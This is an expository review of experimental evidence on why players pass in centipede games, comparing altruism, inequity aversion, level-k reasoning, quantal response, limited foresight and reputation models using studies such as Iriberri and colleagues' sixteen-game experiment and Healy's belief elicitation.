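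Elmshauser (2022), in *Altruism and Ambiguity in the Centipede game*, builds a model in which people differ both in altruism and in how they respond to ambiguity. In its only equilibrium, nobody randomises. People stop at different moves because their preferences differ, which is arguably more natural than McKelvey and Palfrey's model, where identical selfish players must randomise between taking and passing in exactly the right proportions. Elmshauser's model fits centipede data better than McKelvey and Palfrey's two-type model or quantal response equilibrium. It fits best when about 90% of players are ambiguity-averse and only 10% are altruistic.

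Ambiguity can make people stop, but Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game* that it can also keep them passing for many moves. A model that allows for both responses is flexible, which makes its better fit less impressive.

Elmshauser's figure of 10% for the share of altruists is twice McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate and about a third of Levine's. The figures differ partly because the definitions do. McKelvey and Palfrey's altruists always pass, while Levine's are on the borderline and pass only to people they think well of. The rest of the difference depends on whether the remaining behaviour is modelled as mistakes, spite or caution. These are hard to tell apart from choices in the game, but asking players what they expect can help. Healy did so and found that selfish players passed early because they correctly expected altruists to pass back.

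## How could limited reasoning produce the same behaviour?

Selfish players may keep passing even if nobody is kind or expects kindness. They might expect mistakes, misjudge how the other player thinks, look only a few moves ahead, or fail to distinguish between the other player's early and late moves. Economists have modelled each of these possibilities.

### Mistakes that players expect from each other

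In a quantal response equilibrium, players make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual version sets the chance of taking with the logit formula:

chance of taking = 1/(1 + exp(−λ*D*))

Here *D* is the expected payoff from taking minus the expected payoff from passing, and λ measures how accurately players choose. If λ is zero, they are equally likely to take or pass, and as λ rises, mistakes become rarer. Players also know how often others make mistakes and allow for this when they choose.

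Kawagoe and Takizawa estimated a λ of 1.23 (with payoffs in dollars) from the first round of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game. Working back from the last move gives these values:

| Move | Taking is worth | Passing is worth | Chance of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 88% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.49 | 54% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.61 | 27% |
| 1 | $0.40 | $1.18 | 28% |

A small chance of error at the end of the game is enough to make early passing profitable. At move 4, the second mover passes by mistake 12% of the time. This raises the value of passing at move 3 from $0.80 to $1.49, because the first mover might end up with $6.40. Taking is still slightly better, but a mistake costs only 11 cents, so first movers pass almost half the time. That makes passing at move 2 worth twice as much to the second mover as taking.

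This explanation requires players to expect mistakes as well as make them. A player with the same λ who thought the opponent would never make a mistake would take at move 1 about 56% of the time, twice as often as in the table.

The model is weakest at the start of the game. The amounts are small, so a mistake costs little, and the formula predicts that 28% of first movers will take even though passing is worth almost three times as much. None of the 29 first movers in the first round chose to take.

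Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as multiplying λ by four. The predicted rate of taking rises from 28% to 48% at move 1 and from 27% to 85% at move 2, so games end much sooner.

### Thinking one step further than the opponent

Level-k models assume that players choose the best response to their beliefs, but that those beliefs may be wrong. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent, who chooses without any strategy. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, and so on. Researchers usually assume that nobody is actually at level 0.

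In the six-move doubling game, the first mover gets 40, 20, 160, 80, 640 or 320 cents if someone takes at moves 1 to 6, and 2,560 if nobody does. Iriberri and colleagues assume that a level-0 opponent is equally likely to take at the first, second or third opportunity or never. A first mover who believes this can expect:

| First mover's plan | Expected payoff in cents |
|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 40 |
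| Take at move 3 | ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 160 = 125 |
| Take at move 5 | ¼ × 20 + ¼ × 80 + ½ × 640 = 345 |
| Pass throughout | ¼ × 20 + ¼ × 80 + ¼ × 320 + ¼ × 2,560 = 745 |

A level-1 first mover therefore passes at every move, as an altruist would, but does so to make money. A level-1 second mover expects to earn 62.5, 172.5 or 372.5 cents by taking at move 2, 4 or 6, and 212.5 cents by never taking, so this player takes at move 6.

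A level-2 first mover expects the opponent to take at move 6 and so takes at move 5. A level-2 second mover expects the opponent to pass throughout and so waits until move 6 to take. A level-3 first mover behaves like a level-2 first mover, with the same expectation, but a level-3 second mover expects the opponent to take at move 5 and so takes at move 4.

| Level | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
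| 1 | Passes throughout | Takes at move 6 |
| 2 | Takes at move 5 | Takes at move 6 |
| 3 | Takes at move 5 | Takes at move 4 |
| 4 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |

Two level-2 players finish at move 5 and two level-3 players at move 4. These were the most common endings in the first round of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move games. A first mover would have to be at level 6 to take immediately. In the four-move game, two level-2 players finish at move 3 and two level-3 players at move 2, so the model also explains why shorter games end sooner. (Kawagoe and Takizawa list the level-2 second mover in that game as taking at move 2. But this player expects the opponent to keep passing, so waiting until move 4 pays $3.20 instead of $0.80.)

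The predictions can depend on what level-0 players do. Kawagoe and Takizawa tried three assumptions about these players: they choose a plan at random, toss a coin at each move, or always pass. In the doubling game, all three assumptions lead to the same choices at every higher level, so behaviour in that game can't distinguish between them.

The two assumptions about level-0 players lead to different predictions in Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey's constant-sum game, where the players start with an equal split of $3.20 and each pass makes the division more unequal. Level-1 players wait until the end if they expect level-0 players always to pass. If level-0 players instead choose a plan at random, a level-1 first mover takes at move 3 and a level-1 second mover at move 2. When Kawagoe and Takizawa ran the six-move version, 34 of 44 games ended in the first two moves, which fits the assumption of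 random plans much better.

### Changing levels with experience

In most level-k models, a player's level never changes. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, let players change level as they learn. A level-0 player always passes, and a level-*k* player takes at any of the last *k* moves. Players can reason to any level, but choose the one they expect to earn them the most, given their beliefs about others. A player may therefore wait despite knowing that some opponents would take early, because most opponents would not.

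Limited reasoning predicts that players with the same initial beliefs take at the same distance from the end, so play continues for more moves in longer games. It also predicts that cooperation unravels with repetition, because players never meet the level-0 opponents they may have expected.

The speed of unravelling depends on a selfish player's one-in-seven threshold for passing. Suppose a player starts sure that opponents always pass, but gives this belief only as much weight as one observed game. After six games without meeting an opponent who always passes, the estimated chance of meeting one falls to 1/7, and the player moves up from level 1. It takes another 42 games before all the level-2 players have moved up, so a ten-game session should show only the beginning of the unravelling.

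Ho and Su fitted their learning model separately to McKelvey and Palfrey's Caltech and Pasadena students, and found that learning improved the fit only for Caltech. The negative log-likelihood for Caltech (lower is better) was 306 with learning, 312 with fixed levels, and 330 for a model with selfish players and a few altruists. For Pasadena, the best estimates implied no learning within ten games, so the learning and fixed-level versions both scored 515, while the model with altruists scored 519. The published version, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013), also uses the model to explain failures of backward induction in two bargaining experiments.

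Ho and Su reject social preferences because two players with the same, known inequity aversion would either take at once or pass throughout. But that argument doesn't rule out a mixture of selfish players and altruists. In their own model, nobody passes at the last move, yet both players passed throughout in 9% of Caltech's four-move games. Ho and Su acknowledge this and suggest adding social preferences to the model.

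### Seeing only part of the game

Players may use backward induction correctly but apply it only to the next few moves. Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, found that most participants in three experiments looked between two and four steps ahead. In a six-move centipede game, someone who looks two moves beyond their own can't foresee the end until move 4. Before then, they may pass if the growing payoffs make the rest of the game look attractive, but at move 4 they take. In Mantovani's (2015) *Limited backward induction*, players took turns adding to a running total, and whoever reached the final number won a prize. When a smaller prize was available along the way, most players worked out how to win it before working out how to win the main one. In the paper's model, players look further ahead when more money is at stake.

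Limited foresight is hard to distinguish from low levels of reasoning. Iriberri and colleagues found that players who looked two or three moves ahead would behave much like level-1 and level-2 players in their games, and that adding them didn't improve the model. Other experiments provide more support for limited foresight. In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, Rampal (2022) presents a model in which players can be unsure how far ahead their opponents see. A model of this kind fitted better than level-k or quantal response in two experiments in Rampal's (2020) *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2024) studied game contestants and found that, even with large prizes at stake, many seemed to think only about beating the next contestant.

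Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based model (2005) assumes that players group several of an opponent's moves together and expect the same behaviour at each. Their expectations are right on average but can be wrong at any particular move. Suppose the second mover in the four-move game always passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. A first mover who groups these moves expects a pass half the time. At move 3, passing then seems worth 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 6.40 = $3.60, against $1.60 for taking, so the first mover passes and gets only $0.80. The game ends at move 4 every time, and a first mover who tracks only the average never discovers the error. Iriberri and colleagues note that passing is an equilibrium in this model only if payoffs grow fast enough and players group the moves in a suitable way.

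### Level-k against a model with altruists

Kawagoe and Takizawa compared level-k with quantal response, both with and without altruists who always pass. They used first-round data from the two original experiments and added their own sessions in Japan, with 44 pairs for each type of game. Lower scores are again better.

| Game | Mistakes only | Mistakes and altruists | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
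| Doubling, four moves, original | 48.2 | 43.3 | 37.7 |
| Doubling, six moves, original | 57.7 | 53.0 | 47.2 |
| Doubling, six moves, Japan | 91.9 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| Constant sum, six moves, original | 38.5 | 37.8 | 35.9 |
| Constant sum, ten moves, original | 97.0 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Constant sum, six moves, Japan | 57.3 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

The level-k model fits all three doubling games best. The difference in fit is largest in the Japanese sessions, where 57% of games ended at move 5. Level-k predicts 56%, and quantal response with altruists predicts 19%.

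Level-k can fit the data more flexibly because it has up to four adjustable parameters, while the model with mistakes and altruists has two. In the four-move game it matches the frequencies of all five endings almost exactly, as expected with four parameters. A standard correction penalises each parameter by adding one point to the model's score. After this correction, level-k still scores better in all three doubling games, but in the constant-sum games it roughly ties with the altruist model once and scores worse twice. In the 2012 published version, Kawagoe and Takizawa likewise concluded that, in general, level-k does better in games with a growing sum and quantal response with altruists does better in constant-sum games.

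The constant-sum result gives little support to altruism. Adding altruists improves the score by less than one point in each of those games, so quantal response alone fits almost as well. In the doubling games, adding altruists does improve the fit, but the best estimates of their share are between 24% and 31%, far above McKelvey and Palfrey's 5%.

Level-k's success in the doubling games is good evidence that players misjudge each other, but weaker evidence that nobody is altruistic. In the first round of the original four-move game, three of the ten second movers who reached the last move passed, which a selfish player at any level would do only by mistake.

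### Changing the game

Several models can fit the same game, so a better test is to change the game and see whether behaviour changes as each model predicts. Raising the stakes is useful because players with fixed levels of reasoning should behave the same. Kawagoe and Takizawa describe a three-player centipede game in which 6 of 20 first-round games ended at the first move when players could win thousands of dollars, compared with 1 of 20 when they played for small amounts. They suggest that people reason further when more is at stake, but the basic level-k model doesn't include this.

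Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocity model has the opposite problem. Because it multiplies two amounts of money, quadrupling the stakes makes reciprocity four times as important relative to a player's own payoff, so the model predicts more passing at high stakes. Kawagoe and Takizawa point out that in a centipede game with steadily rising payoffs, the model predicts passing until the last move if at least one player is reciprocal enough, whereas real players take more often as the game goes on.

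The table shows how the other models' predictions differ from their predictions for the four-move doubling game. In the last column, a pass at move 4 gives each player $2. Only inequity aversion predicts that this payoff could make the game last longer.

| Model | All payoffs quadruple | Two more moves | Sum stays constant | Equal split after a final pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Ends sooner | Lasts longer | Ends sooner | Ends sooner |
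| Level-k | No change | Lasts longer | Ends sooner | Ends sooner |
| Limited foresight | Ends sooner if players look further ahead | Lasts longer | Ends sooner | Little change |
| Analogy-based expectations | No change | Lasts longer | Ends sooner | Ends sooner |
| Linear altruism, both players' *w* between 2/7 and 1 | No change | Still pass throughout | Take at once | Take at move 4 |
| Inequity aversion | No change | Still take at once | Take at once | Lasts longer if players expect others to accept the split |
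| Selfish players and a few altruists | No change | Lasts longer | Ends sooner | Ends sooner |

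## Which explanation survives when the payoffs are redesigned?

In the doubling game, a pass gives the opponent more than it costs the player who passes, so an altruist has a reason to do it. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey took that reason away in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The total in their game is always $3.20, and the players start with $1.60 each. According to Engineering & Science, the first pass moves a quarter of one pile to the other, and each later pass moves a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one. The six-move version has these payoffs, to the nearest cent:

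| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at move 1 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Second mover takes at move 2 | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| First mover takes at move 3 | $2.30 | $0.90 |
| Second mover takes at move 4 | $0.68 | $2.52 |
| First mover takes at move 5 | $2.69 | $0.51 |
| Second mover takes at move 6 | $0.38 | $2.82 |
| Both pass throughout | $2.92 | $0.28 |

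By backward induction, a selfish first mover takes at once, as in the doubling game. Unlike in that game, taking at once also produces the only equal split.

### Why altruism and fairness both favour taking

When one player gets *x*, the other gets 3.20 − *x*, so a linear altruist's utility is

U = *x* + *w*(3.20 − *x*) = 3.20*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*

For any *w* below 1, this rises and falls with the player's own payoff, so the altruist ranks the outcomes, and any gamble between them, exactly as a selfish player does. In the doubling game, mild altruism made a player willing to pass at a lower chance of the opponent passing next, but here it doesn't change the chance required. To pass at move 1, a player who plans to take at the next opportunity needs a 36% chance that the opponent will pass next. The required chance rises to 68% at move 2 and 80% at move 3. In the doubling game, a selfish player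 needs only 14% at every move.

An inequity-averse player has even less reason to pass than a selfish one. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who gets *d* more than $1.60 values the outcome at 1.60 + *d*(1 − 2β), because their lead over the other player is 2*d*. If β is above 1/2, the opening split is the best outcome in the game, and no belief about the opponent can justify a pass. With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, the first mover would need a 74% chance that the opponent will pass to justify passing, about twice what a selfish first mover needs. Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences don't explain passing either, since moving away from the equal split lowers the smaller payoff without raising the total.

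Reciprocity is harder to exclude. A first mover who passes lets the second mover take $2.00 instead of receiving $1.60, and a grateful second mover might pass back. If the first mover then took, the second mover would lose $1.10 and the first mover would gain it. Many second movers in the trust game make the same dollar-for-dollar sacrifice. But the first mover's pass is a kindness only if it isn't an attempt to get $2.30 by taking on the next turn.

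Altruism could also increase passing by reducing the utility a player loses from a mistake. With a *w* of 0.3, every difference in utility is 30% smaller than the difference in the player's own payoff. Players in a quantal response model make mistakes more often when they lose less from them. This altruist would therefore pass by mistake more often than an equally careful selfish player, but mistakes would still cause most of the passing.

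### What people did when the total couldn't grow

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey ran nine sessions using games of six and ten moves. More than half of the games went past the first move, but players took much sooner than in the doubling game. The chance of a take rose so quickly after the first move that very few games reached the later moves. Players moved closer to the equilibrium as they gained experience. Iriberri and colleagues report that the experiment produced no evidence of people who always pass, the type McKelvey and Palfrey had used to explain play in the doubling game.

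Fey and colleagues compared two kinds of model. In one, players always mean to take but sometimes fail to. In the other, quantal response equilibrium, players also allow for each other's mistakes. A version of quantal response fitted best and accounted for all the main features of the data. The payoffs help explain why. If the opponent takes next, passing costs a player 40 cents at move 1, $1.10 at move 2 and about $1.62 at move 3. Under quantal response, costlier mistakes are rarer, so the model predicts many early passes and few late ones.

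The experiment shows that people will pass even when passing doesn't increase the total. When the total does grow, they might pass for more than one reason, so separating those reasons requires comparing the two kinds of game. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, compared them using 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Half played a three-move game in which the total rose from 30 to 50 and then 70 points, and the other half played a game with the total fixed at 50. Wang chose the payoffs so that a selfish player needed the same confidence in the opponent to pass in both games. A selfish first mover should pass if they think the chance of a pass at move 2 is above 1/3, and a selfish second mover should pass if they think the chance of a pass at move 3 is above 2/3.

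Participants chose their moves, then said what they thought their opponents had chosen and were paid for accuracy. When the total grew, first movers more often planned to pass once and take at move 3. Players in both roles were also less likely to make the choice that would earn them the most given their stated expectations. Wang attributes this to players who value a larger total as well as their own payoff.

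The evidence is suggestive. The p-value for the difference in money-maximising choices is 0.02 for first movers and 0.09 for second movers, and the p-value for the difference in first movers' passing is 0.06. First movers also expected more passing when the total grew, so optimism may account for some of their own passing. Although Wang made the thresholds equal, a mistake could still cost more in one game than in the other, which would make mistakes more common in the game where they cost less.

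### Sixteen games instead of two

Iriberri and colleagues thought the two standard games were poorly suited to separating the explanations. Most of the leading theories predict stopping in the middle or near the end of the doubling game, and most predict stopping near the start of the constant-sum game. A theory can therefore fit both games without being right about why people pass.

A centipede game requires only that taking now pays a player less than taking at their next turn, and more than passing and having the opponent take. The two players' total payoff can rise, fall or stay constant from one move to the next. The researchers designed 16 six-move games, eight with a rising total, two with a constant one, two with a falling one and four in which it went up and down. Taking at the first move gave a 40–10 split in half the games and 16 points each in the other half. The set included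 the original six-move doubling game and the constant-sum game of Fey and colleagues.

In May 2015, 151 people at the University of the Basque Country played all 16 games, 76 as first movers and 75 as second movers. They kept the same role throughout and chose one of four plans for each game: take at their first, second or third opportunity, or never take. They learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end. Each person was then paid for three games picked by the computer, with a randomly matched opponent in each. The average payment was €17.50.

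Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from earlier games, and their choices reflect what they thought when they first saw each set of payoffs. But they chose a plan instead of responding to real passes, and both Hu and colleagues and García-Pola and colleagues found that this can make people stop later. The distortion in the 16-game study was probably modest, because simulated pairings of its participants produced results close to those of most earlier experiments with the two standard games.

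The table covers six of the games. "Risk" is what the first mover loses by passing at move 1 if the second mover takes at move 2.

| Game | First movers who took at once | First movers who never took | Second movers who took at their first chance | Second movers who never took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling game (risk 20 of 40 points) | 4% | 22% | 19% | 4% |
| Rising total, risk 2 of 40 points | 16% | 38% | 57% | 1% |
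| Rising total, risk 38 of 40 points | 66% | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| Constant sum, original (risk 4 of 16 points) | 22% | 7% | 64% | 0% |
| Constant sum, risk 1 of 16 points | 12% | 5% | 29% | 1% |
| Falling total | 64% | 9% | 71% | 3% |

A growing total was neither necessary nor sufficient for passing. In both constant-sum games, more than three-quarters of first movers passed at move 1. In one of the games with a rising total, two-thirds took at once, because passing could reduce their payoff from 40 points to 2. Someone who cared only about the total would have passed throughout all eight games in which it rose, but only 12% of the choices in those games fitted that description. Milder altruists would also hesitate to risk 38 points, so this result is evidence mainly against strong altruism.

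Selfish players would also have passed in many of these games if they had known how others would play. In the doubling game, a first mover facing these second movers would have earned an average of 40 points by taking at move 1, 134 by waiting until move 3, 375 by waiting until move 5, and 290 by never taking. Waiting until move 5, the most profitable plan, was also the most popular, chosen by 41% of first movers. In the original constant-sum game, taking at once was worth 16 points and passing once before taking at move 3 was worth 15.96, so the 59% of first movers who chose to pass once gave up only 0.04 points.

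The second movers in the doubling game provide a more direct check on altruism. Anyone whose altruism weight is above 2/7 should plan never to take, whatever they expect the opponent to do. Only three of the 75 second movers (4%) planned this, which is close to McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate that one player in twenty is an altruist and far below Levine's 28%.

The 24% of second movers who never took in the high-risk game may not be a counterexample, because it is hard to tell whether they were being generous. Most first movers in that game took immediately, and a second mover who expected this had little reason to care which plan to choose.

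### Making the explanations compete

Iriberri and colleagues turned each explanation into a type of player with a predicted plan for every game, then used a mixture model to estimate what share of the participants belonged to each type. The model assumes that each person belongs to one type across all 16 games, so an explanation can't gain support by fitting some of a person's choices while another explanation fits the rest.

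Selfish equilibrium players take at once in every game. Simple altruists aim for the largest total and expect their opponents to do the same. Simple inequity-averse players choose the plan that could lead to the smallest gap between the payoffs. A fourth type chooses plans that lead to efficient outcomes, where nobody could get more without someone else getting less. Optimists aim for the highest payoff the game could give them. The remaining types are players at levels 1, 2 and 3 in a level-k model and players in a quantal response equilibrium.

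Every type can make mistakes. In the simpler version of the model, a player follows the type's prediction with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the four plans at random. If a type predicts only one plan, the chance of choosing it is therefore

1 − ε + ε/4

and the chance of choosing any other particular plan is ε/4. When a type is indifferent between several plans, the model divides the probability among them, so vague predictions earn less credit. In the other version, a player who departs from the type's prediction is less likely to make a costly mistake than a cheap one. (Quantal response players have their own formula for mistakes in both versions.)

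| Type | Share if all mistakes are equally likely | Share if costly mistakes are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish equilibrium | 9% | 10% |
| Simple altruist | 2% | 1% |
| Simple inequity averse | 3% | 2% |
| Efficiency seeker | 0% | Not included |
| Optimist | 3% | 3% |
| Level 1 | 29% | 41% |
| Level 2 | 18% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 10% | 6% |
| Quantal response | 28% | 29% |

Level-k players make up 57% of participants in one version and 55% in the other. The researchers then dropped the types that had tiny shares or chose almost at random, and re-estimated the rest. Depending on the version, 63% or 57% of participants were then at one of the three levels, 27% or 29% were in the quantal response group, 8% or 11% played the selfish equilibrium, and 3% were optimists. The 3% classed as simple inequity-averse players in the first version had an error rate of 1, so that type did not explain their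 choices.

A count that doesn't depend on the statistical model gives a similar result. Of the 151 participants, 69 followed at least one type's predictions in ten or more games. Two of those 69 fitted two levels equally well, and the other 67 best matched the selfish equilibrium (25 people), level 1 (22), level 2 (11), level 3 (5), optimism (3) and simple altruism (1).

The mixture also predicts choices that weren't used to estimate it. The researchers left out one game at a time, estimated the types from the other 15, and predicted each person's choice in the missing game. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. The mixture improved on that by almost 90%, so it was right nearly half the time. A mixture with only level-k players improved on guessing by just under 80%. To check whether they had missed a common way of playing, the researchers also tried adding each participant's choices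 as a possible new type. The only promising candidates came from people who seemed to switch between neighbouring levels.

The types fit individual players less closely than their shares suggest. Level-1 players have an ε of 0.59, so they choose the level-1 plan only about 56% of the time, while selfish equilibrium players follow their type about 76% of the time and the few optimists about 95%. The split between levels also depends heavily on how the model treats mistakes. Changing that treatment raises level 1's share from 29% to 41% and lowers level 2's from 18% to 8%. The data provide much stronger evidence that most people had mistaken expectations or made mistakes than they do for any exact account of how many steps people reasoned.

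Iriberri and colleagues found that versions of level-k and quantal response in which players choose whole plans fitted better than versions in which they choose move by move. The better fit may partly reflect how the experiment asked for choices.

### Letting people care a little

The simple altruist values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. Few people could meet that standard, so a share of 1% or 2% is little evidence of how common milder altruism is. Iriberri and colleagues therefore estimated a second set of models in which the altruism weight could take any value from 0 to 1. They did the same for the two weights in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

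When all mistakes are equally likely, this flexible version classifies 8% of participants as altruists, with an estimated altruism weight of 0.22, and 6% as inequity averse, with a β of 0.08 and an α of 0.55. Together the two types make up 14% of participants, up from 5% with their simple versions. The drop in selfish equilibrium players from 9% to 1% accounts for more than half of the 14%. The quantal response share falls from 28% to 24%, and the total for level-k hardly changes.

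The new labels barely change how these people are predicted to behave. Of the 32 decisions, one for each role in each of the 16 games, the prediction for altruists differs from that for a selfish equilibrium player in six, and the prediction for inequity-averse players differs in two. In all but one of those cases, the altruist or inequity-averse player is indifferent between several plans, often including the selfish one. Iriberri and colleagues conclude that people in these two groups have almost no social concerns, and that preferences play a negligible role in explaining why people depart from equilibrium. They kept that conclusion in the published version (2020).

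The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A person with an altruism weight of 0.22 would give up 22 cents to give a stranger a dollar, so these people are not indifferent to others, but the weight is too small to change many choices in these games. In the doubling game, it falls short of the 2/7, or about 0.29, needed to pass to an opponent who will take. When the researchers assumed that costly mistakes were rarer, the altruists' share rose to 10%, and their estimated weight was 0.29 or 0.19, depending on which other types were in the model. The 0.29 estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so the data don't firmly establish whether these people are above or below it.

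The experiment can detect strong altruism more easily than weak altruism. A selfish equilibrium player and an altruist with a weight of 0.1 would make the same choice in all 32 decisions. At a weight of 0.3, their choices would differ in about 11 decisions, at 0.5 in about 16, and at 1 in about 26. The experiment could therefore detect moderately strong altruists who play the game as the model assumes, and it found few.

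The experiment was much less able to detect inequity aversion. A player with roughly the average α and β that Nunnari and Pozzi calculated (0.47 and 0.33) would differ from a selfish equilibrium player in only about five of the 32 decisions, and each participant made 16. The inequity-averse group's α of 0.55 is slightly above that average, so low estimated weights don't fully explain why these players look selfish. Their dislike of being behind gives them another reason to make the same choices as selfish equilibrium players.

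### Altruists who expect to meet altruists

The flexible model also assumes that each person expects the opponent to share their preferences. An altruist with a weight of 0.22 expects an opponent with the same weight, and in the doubling game's equilibrium for two such players, they take at once. But an altruist with that weight who was unsure about the opponent would pass at move 1 if they thought the chance of a pass at move 2 was above 3.5%. In this experiment, 81% of second movers were willing to pass at move 2.

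Someone could care about the other player as much as the estimated altruists do, have accurate expectations, and still behave nothing like them. The model would probably place this person at one of the levels or in the quantal response group, as it would someone who is mildly altruistic and thinks only one step ahead. Iriberri and colleagues treat preferences, mistakes and mistaken expectations as competing explanations, but all three can apply to the same person.

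This doesn't show that altruism caused the passes. A selfish player with accurate expectations would also pass at move 1, since 81% is far above the 14% that a selfish player needs. The large level-k share is good evidence that most people didn't need altruism to behave as they did, but it doesn't show that they were selfish.

### Selfish players who expect altruists

The types discussed so far leave out McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation, in which selfish players pass because a few opponents might be altruists. Iriberri and colleagues tested it separately by adding a reputation type, a selfish player who believes that a certain share of people are altruists trying to maximise the total payoff. This gives the theory a better chance than McKelvey and Palfrey's assumption that altruists always pass, because it lets altruists take at once in games where the total falls. The researchers estimated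 the believed share from the data and didn't require it to match the actual share.

The reputation type accounts for 8% of participants when the model includes every type, and 10% or 11% after the researchers drop the unsuccessful types. Most of these participants were previously classified as level-k players. In the final version, the three levels account for 53% of participants and the reputation type for 11%. Their total of 64% is close to the 63% that level-k had on its own.

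To fit the data, these players have to think that between 63% and 68% of people are altruists. That is far above McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of 5%, and simple altruists made up only 1% or 2% of players in this experiment. Players with such optimistic beliefs don't need to imitate an altruist. In the doubling game, a selfish first mover who thinks that 68% of second movers will never take should pass throughout, and a selfish second mover should wait until move 6. A level-1 player chooses the same plans, so the two explanations are nearly impossible to separate in that game. Across all 16 games, their predictions agree more than half the time.

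Iriberri and colleagues also argue that reputation couldn't have mattered because participants never saw anyone else's choices. That rules out trying to impress an opponent across games, but not the reasoning within a game. A plan to pass twice and then take is profitable only against someone who plans to keep passing, and a player can think about which kinds of people choose such plans without watching them do it.

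The original reputation model assumes that everyone knows the true share of altruists. The estimates are strong evidence against it as a general explanation, because few participants fitted any version of the model and those who did had badly wrong beliefs. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey had already rejected the model for constant-sum games, and McKelvey and Palfrey rejected it again in 1998 when they reanalyzed their original data.

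A looser version of the idea is still possible, in which selfish people expect some kindness without agreeing on how much or working out an equilibrium. The reputation type gives everyone in it the same belief, so it would miss a population in which one person expects 10% of opponents to be generous and another expects 40%.

Level-k doesn't rule out a belief in other people's kindness either. Level-1 players expect the opponent to choose randomly among the four plans, so they think there is a 25% chance that the opponent will never take. But a player who believed that a quarter of people were too generous to take, and that the rest would stop at various points, would make the same choices. Iriberri and colleagues found little support for a version in which level-1 players expect every opponent to maximise the total. That makes a belief in universal altruism unlikely, but people may still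 expect a mixture of kindness, carelessness and greed.

To find out which one people have in mind, researchers need to measure preferences and beliefs directly, as Healy did in *Epistemic Experiments* (2017).

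## What do players' measured preferences and beliefs show?

In *Epistemic Experiments*, Paul Healy asked students at Ohio State University what they wanted and expected when playing, paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers, and checked whether their moves followed from those answers. The students said how much they valued every possible pair of payoffs. They also estimated the chance that the opponent would take at each later move, guessed what the opponent expected of them, and said how likely the opponent's choices were to fit the opponent's own values and expectations.

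### Paying people to say what they want

Suppose an outcome gives the student $5 and the other player $10. The student states what chance of $20 for each player, with nothing otherwise, would be just as good. Healy then draws a percentage at random. If it is higher than the student's answer, the players get the drawn chance of $20 each. If not, they get the $5 and $10. Exaggerating can only hurt the student. For example, a student whose true answer is 60% but who says 70% gets the $5 and $10 when the draw is 65%, despite preferring a 65% chance of $20 each.

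The answer works as a score from 0 to 100 for that pair of payoffs, and it reflects both concern for the other player and attitude to risk. Healy measured expectations similarly, by comparing a bet on the opponent's plan with a known chance of winning the same prize. At the end, he paid each student for only one randomly chosen move or answer.

Answering so many questions could change how people play, so Healy reran two of his centipede games with 84 other students and no questions. The games ended at about the same points with and without the questions (p = 0.78 and 0.61), but with only 40 to 62 games per condition, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

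### Three prices for a pass

Each student played one of three six-move centipede games four times, with a new opponent each time. Healy asked his questions in the last two rounds. In the low-cost game, a first mover who takes at once gets $12 and leaves the opponent $9. If the first mover passes and the second mover takes, the first mover gets $11 and the second gets $15, so the pass costs the first mover $1 and gives the opponent $6 more. In the high-cost game, the first mover gets $24 and the opponent $21 if the first mover takes at once, and they get $22 and $24 if the first mover passes and the second mover takes. In the winner-take-all game, whoever takes gets almost all the money, and a first mover who takes at once gets $15 and leaves the opponent $1.

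Healy calls a player an altruist at a given move if passing is a dominant strategy over the next three moves, meaning it is at least as good as taking, no matter what the opponent does next. The label depends on the payoffs, so the same person can be an altruist in one game and not in another. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs, and the last three rows are Healy's results.

| | Low-cost | High-cost | Winner-take-all |
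|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight needed to pass to an opponent who will take | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Chance of an opponent's pass that a selfish player needs | 17% | 67% | 78% to 85% |
| Cases in which passing was dominant | 43.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Median chance of a pass expected by non-altruists | 40% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Endings in the last round | None in the first three moves | Over two-thirds in the first two moves | 68% at the first move |

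Taking was rarely the dominant choice. In the last round of the high-cost game, players had a dominant choice in 29% of cases, and it was taking in only slightly more than half of those. In most cases, therefore, the best choice depended on what the player expected.

In the low-cost game, altruists passed 89.7% of the time. They made up 43.7% of players, so they alone should produce a pass in about 39% of encounters, more than twice the chance a selfish player needs to justify passing. Non-altruists expected about that much passing, and 77% of their choices were the best response given their preferences and beliefs. In the other two games, non-altruists expected far too little passing to justify the risk, and play usually ended quickly.

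These results support a simpler explanation than McKelvey and Palfrey's reputation model. Selfish players in the low-cost game did not need to imitate altruists, because enough opponents would pass anyway.

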